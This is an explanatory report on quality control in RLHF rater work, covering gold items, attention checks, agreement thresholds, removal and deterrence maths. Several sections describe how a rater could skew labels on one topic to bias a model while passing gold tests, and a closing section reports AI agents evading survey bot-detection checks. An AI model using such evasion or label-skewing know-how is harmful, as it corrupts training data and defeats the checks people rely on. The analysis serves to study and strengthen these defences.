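# Quality control of human feedback for AI models: how well it detects and deters misreporting by raters

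## How human feedback is collected and what can be wrong with a label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of what the models write. A company pays people to compare or score outputs, trains a second model to predict those judgments, and then trains the AI model to write things that the second model scores highly. The method is useful for tasks where no program can check the answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of writing an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot are hard to verify.

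Raters (many papers call them "annotators" or "labelers") give these judgments. In a standard task, the preference comparison, a rater sees two responses to a prompt and says which is better. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The journalist Cox (2026), drawing on leaked documents, reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

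A rater who clicks without reading saves time, and a rater who supports a cause might try to push the model towards it. Companies use five main controls against such misreporting. A gold item is a task the company already has the answer to, mixed unmarked into a rater's work. An attention check tests only whether the rater is reading ("select the first option"). An agreement threshold discards labels, or whole comparisons, on which raters differ too much. Adjudication settles a disagreement through a reviewer, an expert or a discussion. Removal ends a rater's work on the project, and the threat of removal is supposed to keep other raters honest.

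A rater misreports when the label they enter is not their careful judgment of the item under the instructions. The company sees only the label, so misreporting is hard to detect and deter.

### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia built a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. They took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience in software engineering.

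The comparison now joins a rater's queue, where a company can mix in attention checks and gold items (items chosen because they have a clear answer). The checks can lead to a good deal of data being thrown out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, excluded 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

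In the Nvidia project, three to five raters judged each comparison independently. Each chose a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified it in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine but not a language model. Raters could also indicate that neither response was valid, and the project dropped the comparison if even one rater did so.

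Wang and colleagues then applied an agreement threshold. They kept the three labels closest to one another and deleted the rest. For example, if five raters entered +2, +2, +2, +1 and −2, they would keep the three +2s. If the closest three spanned more than two points, they dropped the whole comparison. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded. They give two explanations for a wide spread, that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important, and the rule treats both the same way.

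The resulting agreement was high, at 0.89 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. But Wang and colleagues credit part of that figure to the deletion of outliers, so it is a poor guide to how often the raters agreed before the deletion.

People did more of the checking for *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series. Each annotation went through at least two human reviews. The contractor also deleted labels from raters it deemed "untrusted" or who kept disagreeing with the others. Removal often follows from what other controls find, but a company can have other grounds. In September 2026, several contractors helping to train OpenAI's models reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI*, 2026).

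The surviving labels train the reward model, the model that predicts which output people prefer. It gives each response a number, r. Under a widely used formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels, so a label in favour of response 1 pulls r₁ up and r₂ down. The company then trains the AI model to produce responses with high scores. (One common alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the AI model on the labels themselves.)

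All five controls act before this training starts. Afterward, the company has only the finished model to go by. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can reliably trace a fault in the model back to one rater, because training mixes each rater's labels with everyone else's and often with AI-generated data.

### How often researchers describe these controls

Many projects describe much less checking than Nvidia's. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers report filtering after collection for 669 of the tasks, or 25%. This filtering includes discarding labels or items as well as dropping raters, so dropping raters is probably rarer. The share of tasks with any such filtering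 fell from 28% in 2018–2021 to 24% in 2022–2025.

Descriptions of how a project settled disagreements between raters are about as scarce:

| Way of settling disagreement | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 336 | 12.6% |
| Discussion until consensus | 128 | 4.8% |
| Other or mixed methods | 63 | 2.4% |
| Decision by an expert | 56 | 2.1% |
| Decision by an additional rater | 35 | 1.3% |
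| All labels kept, as a distribution | 14 | 0.5% |
| Vote weighted by reliability or expertise | 5 | 0.2% |
| None described | 2,030 | 76.1% |

The last row includes tasks with a single rater and tasks where the researchers simply averaged the scores. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn that a project may have used a control without reporting it. Only 353 of the tasks were comparisons or preference judgments, and academic papers are an uncertain guide to what AI companies do in private. The extraction has errors too: on whether a paper described filtering, the language model matched the human reference labels 86% of the time. (Two human readers, working separately, matched each other only 66% of the time on the same question.)

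More than half of the researchers who say how they settled disagreements used a majority vote. This discards the dissenting label whatever the reason for the dissent, which is fine if the dissenting label is an error.

### Why an unusual label proves little

A dissenting label is a mistake when raters are asked which of two sentences is in French, but it may not be when they are asked which of two answers is better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too verbose, and a cautious answer that suits a safety-critical question but is irritating in casual conversation. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on collecting preferences from ordinary users, describes true labels for this kind of data as "often nonexistent".

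For a given prompt and pair of responses, Liu and colleagues define p as the probability that a person drawn from the population prefers response 1. A careful rater's label is then the preference of one person drawn from that population.

This can produce frequent disagreement even when no rater is at fault. Suppose p is 0.7, a fairly clear preference. Three careful raters all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, so 63% of such comparisons contain a dissenting label. With five raters, the figure is 83%. A majority of three careful raters picks the response that most people like less in 22% of cases.

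Better instructions do not eliminate disagreement among raters. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, used PhD students as raters and gave them an explicit written criterion for each comparison, but still discarded 15% of its samples because the raters could not reach consensus. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean preference data, concludes that some preferences remain "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even under structured protocols.

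One person's preference can also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the changed choices were probably not all mistakes.

Still, many pairs contain a plainly worse response, and for those p is close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues estimated p for several public datasets and found that most pairs in the Skywork data have a clear winner, while most in the PKU dataset are close to even. A dissenting label is decent evidence that something went wrong when the pair has a clear winner, but no evidence when the pair is close to even.

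### Four sources of an unusual label

In the earlier example, five raters entered +2, +2, +2, +1 and −2. The −2 could have come about in at least four ways, and the recorded number would be the same in each.

The rater may have been careless, giving a label without judging the item. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely case in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. One rater twice scored a response that only repeated the prompt word for word, once at 1 and once at 47 on a 100-point scale. A score of 1 is about right, so the 47 suggests that the rater had not read carefully. Careless labels need not be random. Some raters always click the first option, and others paste in whatever a chatbot recommends, which may not look unusual.

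A second possibility is that the rater misunderstood the task. Nvidia told raters of multilingual prompts to penalize responses in the wrong language. Given a Korean question, a conscientious rater who overlooked that instruction might choose a fluent English answer over a clumsy Korean one.

Or the label may be an honest minority label, meaning a sincere and careful judgment that most other raters would not give. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a chatbot's neutral reply to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" A reader could fairly call the reply balanced or evasive. If four raters think it is balanced and a fifth thinks it is evasive, the fifth has still done the job properly.

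The last problem is deliberate skew, in which a rater knowingly enters a label that departs from their own judgment or from the instructions, in order to influence or damage the model. For example, a rater who wants the model to favour a political party might pick the other response whenever one criticizes the party, even when the criticism is accurate and the instructions ask for accuracy.

These are not always easy to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who departs from the meaning given in the instructions has misunderstood, but if the instructions don't give one, it is hard to see what the rater did wrong. Some labels also reflect no real opinion even though the rater made some effort. Another PRISM rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock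 greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rater could have been careless, or could have had no opinion but been required to enter a number.

The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. A company that removes a rater for misunderstanding the instructions loses someone it could have retrained. If it removes a rater for honestly disagreeing with the majority, it loses the information it was paying for. Retraining a rater who skews labels on purpose only teaches them what the company looks for.

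### A simple model of rater effort

Liu and colleagues offer a simple model of the gap between careful and careless work. With probability η (the Greek letter eta), the rater judges the item, and the label is a draw from the population's preferences as above. Otherwise the label is a coin flip. The probability that the rater picks response 1 is therefore

ηp + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(p − ½)

The rater's effort rate, η, is the share of items they judge carefully, and the company has to estimate it. On a lopsided pair with p = 0.9, a fully careful rater picks response 1 in 90% of cases, a rater with η = 0.8 in 82%, and a rater who never reads in 50%. On an even pair, with p = 0.5, all three pick response 1 half the time, so no amount of data on such pairs can distinguish them by their choices alone. Liu and colleagues explicitly make the simplifying assumption that η is the same for every item, though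 real raters are presumably less careful with long ones.

Two of the four sources fit the model well. Careless labels correspond to the coin flips, as do labels from a rater who always clicks the first option, provided the company shuffles the order of the responses. Honest minority labels correspond to the careful draws that land on the less popular side, which the model rightly counts as good work. Misunderstanding fits badly because the rater judges carefully but answers a different question, with a different p.

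The formula does not cover deliberate skew. Liu and colleagues say that they do not assume bad intentions. They contrast their raters, who misreport at random to save effort, with those in a 2024 paper by Hao and Duan, who misreport to pull the company's conclusions towards their own interests. A rater who judges every item with care and then reverses the answer picks response 1 with probability 1 − p. The formula gives that probability only if η is −1, but η is a share of items and cannot be negative.

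The company would notice if a rater reversed every label. Suppose instead that a rater works carefully and reverses only 2% of labels, all on one topic. If the pairs on that topic are about as lopsided as the rest, the rater's average effort rate is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, the same as for an honest rater who flips a coin on 4% of items. Liu and colleagues give 95% as an example of a target and 80% as an example of a level that brings a penalty, so the rater who skews labels would meet the target and avoid the penalty. At 1,000 labels a week, this rater would reverse 20 labels on that topic every week.

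### When the threat of removal deters

Quality control has to deter misreporting as well as detect it. A short calculation gives the condition under which the prospect of detection changes what raters do.

Let W be what the rater earns in some period. Misreporting brings an extra gain g: for a careless rater the time saved, for a rater who skews labels whatever influence over the model is worth to them, or whatever someone else pays for it. Removal costs the rater L. The company removes a misreporting rater with probability q, and an honest rater, by mistake, with probability f. On average, then, honest work is worth W − fL to the rater, and misreporting is worth W + g − qL. Honest work is worth more only if

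(q − f)L > g

Whether misreporting is worthwhile depends on the difference between q, the share of careless raters removed each month, and f, the share of honest raters removed. Suppose that clicking through without reading saves a rater $30 worth of time a month, and that removal would cost them $600. If the company removes 10% of careless raters and 2% of honest ones, misreporting costs a rater 0.08 × $600 = $48 a month on average, more than the $30 it saves. If the company catches only 5% of careless raters, the cost falls to $18, and misreporting becomes worthwhile. The company could make up for this with a harsher penalty, but L, the loss from being removed, would have to exceed $1,000, and honest raters would then bear an expected loss of more than $20 a month.

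If q equals f, the left side is zero and no penalty is large enough. Even removing a tenth of raters every month gives nobody a reason to be honest if the company's controls cannot distinguish honest raters from dishonest ones. If f is larger than q, the threat of removal does harm. This can happen when honest raters with unusual views disagree with the majority more often than a dishonest rater who copies the majority on every topic except one.

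Even perfect detection (q = 1 and f = 0) is not always enough, because the condition still requires L > g, and L cannot be much more than the job is worth to the rater. An outsider can therefore get skewed labels by paying the rater more than that. The calculation assumes that raters weigh only these gains and losses. Many people dislike lying and would report truthfully without any threat, which amounts to a g below zero.

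Both q and g depend on the kind of misreporting. A rater who clicks at random will fail gold items that honest raters pass, which puts q well above f. A rater who reverses labels on only one topic can answer every gold item on other topics correctly. If the company has no gold items on the reversed topic, gold items don't raise q above f for this rater.

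## Gold items with known answers

A company already knows the answer to a gold item, so it can grade a rater without consulting other raters. This works well for many labelling jobs but is harder for preference comparisons, because many pairs of responses have no right answer.

The method is older than RLHF. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) traces it to a 2008 paper by Sorokin and Forsyth, who proposed secretly adding images with trusted labels to the images that online workers were labelling. (They also proposed having workers grade one another and collecting several labels for every image.)

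By 2010 the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower was routinely using gold items. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes how it used them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers judged whether products matched a shopper's search, at 20 cents for 25 results. They first had to complete 20 gold items as training, and then saw five more for every 20 ordinary items. Workers who got a gold item wrong saw the correct answer and the reason for it. Those with poor accuracy received a warning and then lost access to the task. Of the 149 workers who did the initial training, 33 failed it.

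### From choosing the items to acting on a failure

The company first chooses items that resemble the rest of the work. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) advises managers to allow plenty of time for exploring the data, so that the gold tasks are numerous and varied enough to represent it. It describes gold tasks as ideal for training raters on "objective" projects, where strict rules define the right label.

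Experts often label gold items in advance, according to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023). Scale AI's customer guide, *Improve Quality with Training & Evaluation Tasks*, describes drawing the answers from tasks that have already been audited. Experts are expensive, so gold sets tend to be small, and *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) warns that a small set can give an inaccurate picture of a rater.

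The mix of answers among the gold items also matters. Le and colleagues gave five groups of workers different mixes. About 83% of the real search results were "not matching", while the share of gold items with that answer ranged from 8% to 84%. The majority vote was most accurate, at 87.7%, in the group where the share was 47%. In the group where it was 84%, close to the real mix, the majority vote was right 85% of the time, hardly better than the 82.7% that anyone would get by always answering "not matching". Individual workers did become more accurate as the gold answers came closer to the real mix, but Le and colleagues think that many were just favouring the common answer. For preference comparisons, the equivalent precaution is to put the better response first in about half the gold items. Otherwise a rater who always clicks the first option could pass.

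Next the company mixes the gold items into the raters' work, in proportions that vary a lot. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) inserted two into each set of recordings. In *VIRATrustData* (2022), which labels how far people trusted a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines, a quarter of all questions were gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, or 20 gold items for 400 labels and 100 for 10,000. The rule comes from tasks like guessing a product's price, so it is only a rough guide here. Small gold sets lose their value when a company keeps reusing them.

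Scoring is simple when there are two options, but requiring an exact match would be too strict on a scale like Nvidia's, which runs from −3 to +3. If the gold answer is +2, a rater who enters +3 nearly agrees, while one who enters −2 has the preference backwards. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* suggests partial credit for such cases.

Finally, the company sets a pass mark and decides how to act on raters' scores. It can retrain a rater who fails, send the work back or remove the rater. It can also give high scorers a bonus or more demanding work, such as reviewing other raters. The *VIRATrustData* project removed anyone who failed more than 30% of the test questions and discarded all their labels. Scale AI lets customers automatically remove raters who fall below a threshold.

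Some companies, such as CrowdFlower, have told raters how they did on gold items while they worked. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested this on a tedious job, drawing boxes around up to 14 faces in a photograph. Of the five remedies they tried for the drop in accuracy on crowded pictures, including bonuses and higher pay for harder images, only gold items with feedback helped. An improved version with warnings and bonuses raised accuracy by 7.5% over the baseline. Feedback is most useful for a rater who has misunderstood the task, since it corrects the mistake before it affects hundreds of labels. But it also shows every rater which items were gold.

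### Twenty items and a pass mark of 16

Suppose a company uses 20 preference comparisons as gold items, each with one clearly better response, and sets the pass mark at 16. If a rater gets each item right with probability a, independently of the others, the probability of passing is

Σ C(20, k) aᵏ (1 − a)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 16, 17, 18, 19, 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 20. For a rater who flips a coin, a is 0.5 and all 1,048,576 patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely. Only 6,196 of them contain 16 or more right answers, so the rater passes about 0.6% of the time.

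Careful raters make some mistakes, so let a be 0.95 for a rater who judges every item. For raters who judge only some items and flip a coin on the rest, a is between 0.5 and 0.95. The table also shows a stricter pass mark of 18.

| Rater | Right on each gold item | Passes at 16 | Passes at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every item | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Judges 80% of items | 86% | 86% | 46% |
| Judges half the items | 72.5% | 32% | 6% |
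| Flips a coin every time | 50% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Judges every item, but reverses labels on one topic absent from the gold set | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |

The test almost always catches a rater who never reads. In the earlier deterrence notation, q (the chance of removing the misreporting rater) is 0.994 and f (the chance of removing an honest one) is 0.003. If removal costs a rater $600, as in the earlier example, clicking at random costs the rater about $595 on average and saves $30.

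The test is much worse at catching partial effort. A rater who skips a fifth of the work passes 86% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 18 would catch this rater more often than not, but it would also fail 7.5% of fully careful raters on each test. A larger gold set works better. With 100 items and a pass mark of 90, the rater who skips a fifth of the work passes only 16% of the time, while a fully careful rater still passes 99% of the time.

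Even a small f adds up over repeated tests. If the company repeated the 20-item test every week with fresh items and removed anyone who failed once, it would remove about one careful rater in eight within a year. This is a good reason to warn raters before removing them, as CrowdFlower did. A score of 16 out of 20 is also weak evidence about an individual rater, since it is compatible with a true accuracy from about 58% to 92%.

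The last row shows the rater from earlier who reverses labels on a single topic. This rater passes exactly as often as an honest rater. Adding one gold item on that topic barely helps, because the rater can fail it and still pass the test nearly 99% of the time.

### Choosing gold items for preference comparisons

The example assumed that the company had 20 comparisons with clear answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find them. It models a company that can judge a rater's effort only by gold items and pays a bonus for a good result. The paper concludes from this model that a gold item should have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary work.

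Gold items need clear answers because a company learns very little about a rater's effort from an uncertain one. Liu and colleagues give the example of two responses to the question "What is the history of the bed?" Both are long, competent and similar, and a careful rater could choose either. Suppose a company wants to tell careful raters from raters who choose at random, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. It needs about seven items if careful raters pick the gold answer 95% of the time, but about 265 if they pick it only 60% of the time.

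The second criterion keeps raters from treating gold items differently from other items. Raters who can recognize the gold items can answer those carefully and click through the rest, and their gold results then don't measure the quality of their other labels.

To select the items, Liu and colleagues use a reward model that somebody has already trained. For each pair of responses, the reward model gives a probability P that people prefer the first. The company ranks the pairs by

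|P − ½|

and takes the ones at the top. A pair with P = 0.55 scores 0.05, while pairs with P = 0.98 and P = 0.02 both score 0.48. The selected pairs come from the same pool as the rest of the work, so they have the same format. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred, and suggest having experts check the candidates.

A test of the rule compared a reward model's predictions with the recorded preferences in six public datasets. On most datasets, the predictions matched more than 90% of the recorded preferences for the 10% of pairs the model was most confident about. Agreement was lower for the most confident half of pairs and lowest across all pairs. Two other reward models showed the same pattern.

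The result supports the rule, but some of the data was easier to judge than what raters normally see. Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response in a dataset from Peking University, and they dropped the ties from another. In a third dataset, UltraFeedback, the preferences come from GPT-4, so any agreement is between two AI models.

Without the expert check, an accuracy of 90% would also be too low for a gold set. If two of the 20 gold answers were wrong, a careful rater would miss the 16-item pass mark about 5% of the time, up from 0.3%. Some mismatches are probably errors in the old labels, but a reward model can be wrong even when its confidence is high, particularly where the people who labelled its training data shared a bias. If they favoured long answers too much, the company would be testing whether new raters do the same.

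### An experiment with 90 raters

Liu and colleagues also tried their gold items on people. They recruited 90 raters through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, and asked each of them to choose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons from the Peking University data. Seven comparisons were ordinary items and two were gold.

For 45 raters, the gold items were the two pairs with the reward model's most confident predictions, and they were not visibly marked. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a notice telling them which response to select, as a kind of attention check. All raters received a base payment, and those who answered both gold items correctly earned a bonus of half that amount. Raters read in the instructions that there was a bonus and that the item deciding it would look similar to the others.

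Liu and colleagues then compared accuracy on the seven ordinary items between raters who passed and raters who failed:

| Type of gold item | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked, chosen by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instructed answer | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types of gold item separated better raters from worse ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the unmarked items did so more effectively, but the evidence is weak. Each rater judged only seven ordinary items, so a single item changes a rater's score by 14 points. The gap in scores between raters who passed and raters who failed differs by about 4 points between the two types. Even if equal numbers of raters had passed and failed, chance alone would typically move that difference by about 5 points.

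One of the notices also conflicted with the task. Raters were supposed to choose the safer response, but this notice required them to select one that gave advice on making an ex-partner feel bad through social media. A rater who judged that pair properly but missed the notice would have failed the check. This may have put some good raters in the failing group and narrowed the gap for instructed items.

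The experiment provides even less evidence about incentives, despite the paper's title. Liu and colleagues suggest that the unmarked items influence raters' behaviour more strongly. But both groups were offered the same bonus, and no group worked without one, so the experiment cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The gaps could arise even if nobody changed their behaviour, because careful people tend to do well on both gold and ordinary items. To measure an effect on effort, the researchers would have needed to assign the bonus at random and compare the accuracy of everyone in each group. The raters also did one short job, with no continuing work to lose, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of threatening to remove raters.

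The ordinary items were clear-cut too. So that they could mark answers right or wrong, Liu and colleagues used only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 0.9. The experiment therefore shows that results on very easy comparisons predict results on fairly easy ones.

### Easy questions and contested ones

The main limit of gold items for preference comparisons is that they are unusually easy. Liu and colleagues say that gold items should follow the same distribution as the rest of the work, but the most certain pairs in a pool are also the easiest, even if they have the same format and cover similar topics.

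A rater can exploit this without recognizing any gold items, by glancing at each pair, picking the winner if one is obvious and otherwise clicking at random. If a third of the pairs have an obvious winner, two thirds of this rater's labels are random. The rater still passes the 20-item test as often as a careful one. This strategy seems a natural way to save time, but the effort-rate model leaves it out because it gives each rater a single η.

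AI tools make it easier still. If a reward model is nearly certain about a pair, a chatbot can probably judge it correctly too, so raters who hand everything to a chatbot would probably do very well on gold items chosen for that certainty. Some raters evidently use such tools. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, also reported the firings of OpenAI contractors mentioned earlier.

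*Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* describes an attempt to design gold questions for difficult image-labelling tasks, such as telling apart breeds of birds. Workers would recognise questions that were too easy as tests, while even a motivated worker might fail questions that were too hard. Each bird image has a correct answer, so a company can pay an expert to provide it and use items of medium difficulty. Preference comparisons are often difficult because people want different things, and an expert can't provide a correct answer in those cases.

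Contested pairs are also where misreporting does the most damage. Suppose three raters vote on a pair and two of them are careful. The third rater's vote decides the outcome only if the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. That probability is under 10% for a lopsided pair with p = 0.95 and almost 50% for a close pair with p = 0.55.

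On the closest pairs, random clicking does less harm than deliberate skew, since careful raters would split almost evenly anyway. It matters on pairs where, say, 70% of people prefer one response, because it hides a real preference. Many such pairs concern values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often answer without a genuine preference on the value judgments that matter most for AI alignment.

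A company could easily overlook all this because its accuracy figures come from the gold items. Scale AI's *Rapid Quality*, another page of its documentation, cautions that the project accuracy shown to customers covers only the tasks they selected for evaluation. If a company selects the easiest tenth of its data, a reported accuracy of 97% applies only to that tenth.

### When the company decides the contested answers

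The company could add contested pairs to the gold set and write the answers itself. This extends the test to the items that matter but changes what the test measures.

Suppose the company likes detailed answers, and four of its 20 gold items compare a detailed answer with a short one. A careful rater who prefers short answers gets each of the other 16 items right 95% of the time, but agrees with the company on each of these four only 5% of the time. This rater's chance of passing falls from 99.7% to 51%. With six such items it falls to about 2%, little better than a coin-flipper's. A rater who has no opinion about length but has noticed that the company rewards detail passes easily.

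When gold questions are subjective, a rater's score on them no longer distinguishes carelessness from disagreement. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) argues that quality controls which assume a correct answer cannot separate workers' accuracy from their preferences on subjective questions. The same problem could have arisen in the *VIRATrustData* project, which removed raters who failed the gold questions or agreed too little with others. Chance-corrected agreement was still only about 0.5 afterward, which the project considered reasonable for such a subjective task. If the gold questions were as open to interpretation as the rest, some of the removed raters had probably just read the conversations differently.

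Whether this is a fault depends on what the company wants from its raters. If it wants them to apply a policy, its own answer is right by definition. A gold item that tests whether raters apply Nvidia's rule against responses in the wrong language is fair, even if some raters dislike the rule. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* defines accuracy this way, as following the guidelines and achieving the desired outcome. But if the company wants to learn what people prefer, a gold answer to a contested question puts the company's own preference into the data, and the reward model will learn it as if it were the public's.

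In practice, the same project often needs to resolve disagreement that is noise and preserve disagreement that is signal. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes sorting tasks by how subjective they are so that researchers can do both. For gold items, this would mean writing answers only for questions that the instructions settle, and giving raters those instructions.

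A company can still test raters on contested topics without taking a side. On a political question, for example, it could pair an accurate response with one that invents a quotation. Careful raters of any party should choose the accurate one. The item would catch a rater who backs their own party even when the response is false, but not one who favours the party only when both responses are defensible.

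## Attention checks and repeated items

A gold item needs a known answer, and many contested comparisons don't have one. Attention checks and repeated items avoid this problem. A repeated item is a comparison that the same rater sees twice, so the company can check whether the two labels match. Survey researchers have long used both methods, and most of the evidence on attention checks comes from their work.

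### What attention checks measure

The most common type of attention check is the instructed-answer item, which tells people what to enter. *Transdiagnostic mental health symptom dimensions predict use of flexible model-based inference* (2026), a psychology study, used "Please select strongly agree in response to this question" and excluded anyone who answered differently. It also used trap questions, whose answers should be obvious to anyone who reads them, such as whether the participant has sailed around the world single-handed. It was more lenient with these, accepting the two most plausible answers and allowing each participant one failure.

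A minimum-time rule flags labels that arrive faster than anyone could read the material. Two responses of 300 words each take most people over two minutes to read, so a label after ten seconds is suspicious. A slow label is only weak evidence of care, since a rater can leave the page open and do something else. People who fail instructed-answer items are also more likely to rush, according to research cited in *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*, so the two kinds of check tend to flag the same people. Companies sometimes want raters to work quickly, too. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid raters by the hour and kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

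In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people to score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful AI response would be. At three random points, the prompt was an instruction to give a score in a certain range, such as 40 to 60. The researchers excluded the eight people who failed at least one of these attention checks.

If all three ranges were that wide, somebody who placed the slider at random would pass all three checks only about 1% of the time. Somebody who read 80% of the prompts and guessed on the rest would pass all three about 60% of the time. Checks are weaker in a preference comparison, because a random click on one of two options passes half the time. A rater who looks at every item long enough to notice an instruction, but not long enough to weigh two answers, will pass every check.

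### Who fails

Failure rates vary widely. In *Chronic time pressure as a predictor of symptoms of depression* (2025), 34 of 7,570 people in six European countries failed at least one of three instructed-answer items. In *Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race*, 100 of 930 students failed the single item used. The same paper gives the normal range of exclusions across studies as 1.3% to 39.5% of participants.

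The rate also depends on how many failed checks the researchers allow. *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* found that 55 of 407 students failed at least one check, but only 16 failed more than one. The limit matters more for raters, who may work on a project for months. A careful rater who fails 1% of checks has a 63% chance of failing at least one in the first hundred, so a company that removed raters after a single failure would eventually lose most of its careful ones.

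Honest people fail attention checks for several reasons. Attention lapses in long sessions, and the *PluriHarms* task took a median of 65 minutes. Some checks conflict with the task, like the notice in the experiment with 90 raters that required them to pick the less safe response. Others test something besides attention. *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* (2026) analyses a survey of about 2,000 adults in which one check required respondents to remember a colour mentioned in the consent form. Another included "red-blue colorblindness", which doesn't exist, as a possible answer. A colour-blind person unsure of the condition's name could choose it in good faith.

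Language is another cause. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports researcher Litman's finding that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. A company might want to remove such raters from English-language work, but it would be wrong to conclude they hadn't tried.

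If some groups fail attention checks more often, excluding people who fail removes more of those groups' preferences from the data. In the study of 407 students, Black participants failed more often, while age and gender made no detectable difference. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 33 people who repeatedly failed attention checks with 919 who met all inclusion criteria. The two groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on ADHD, autism and anxiety. The checks may screen out people with these conditions, but inattention alone could also have produced the differences, because people who click at random get middling scores on any questionnaire.

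It is also unclear how much the exclusions improve the data. When the student study dropped everyone who had failed a check, the internal consistency of its worry questionnaire rose negligibly, from 0.931 to 0.935. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (2025) notes that excluding people who fail has improved data in the past but doesn't guarantee that the remaining data is good, and suggests testing the same people twice to find out.

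### AI tools pass attention checks

Attention checks were a reasonable defence when the main worry was people who didn't read. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out that language models reliably follow complex instructions, so they can easily pass a check that consists of an instruction.

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether quality checks could detect an AI agent that answers surveys. The checks included instructed-answer items, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose non-human respondents. The agent went undetected 99.8% of the time, according to *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, 404 Media's report on his 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

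Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than remaining undetected on a managed platform, which verifies identities and compares behaviour across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. The journal rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another has advised it. Their objection about platforms is somewhat persuasive for surveys, where the concern is large numbers of fake participants, but less so for rating work, where a real person with a verified account and a long history can hand the comparisons to a chatbot.

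In a larger study published in October 2026, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave a survey with 12 detection tests to AI agents, to 211 people in person and to respondents on seven platforms. Five of the tests separated the AI agents from the people well. The other seven, including the attention check, either let through more than 95% of the AI agents or failed more than 16% of the people. The successful tests relied on AI agents working differently from people, rather than on their being less able.

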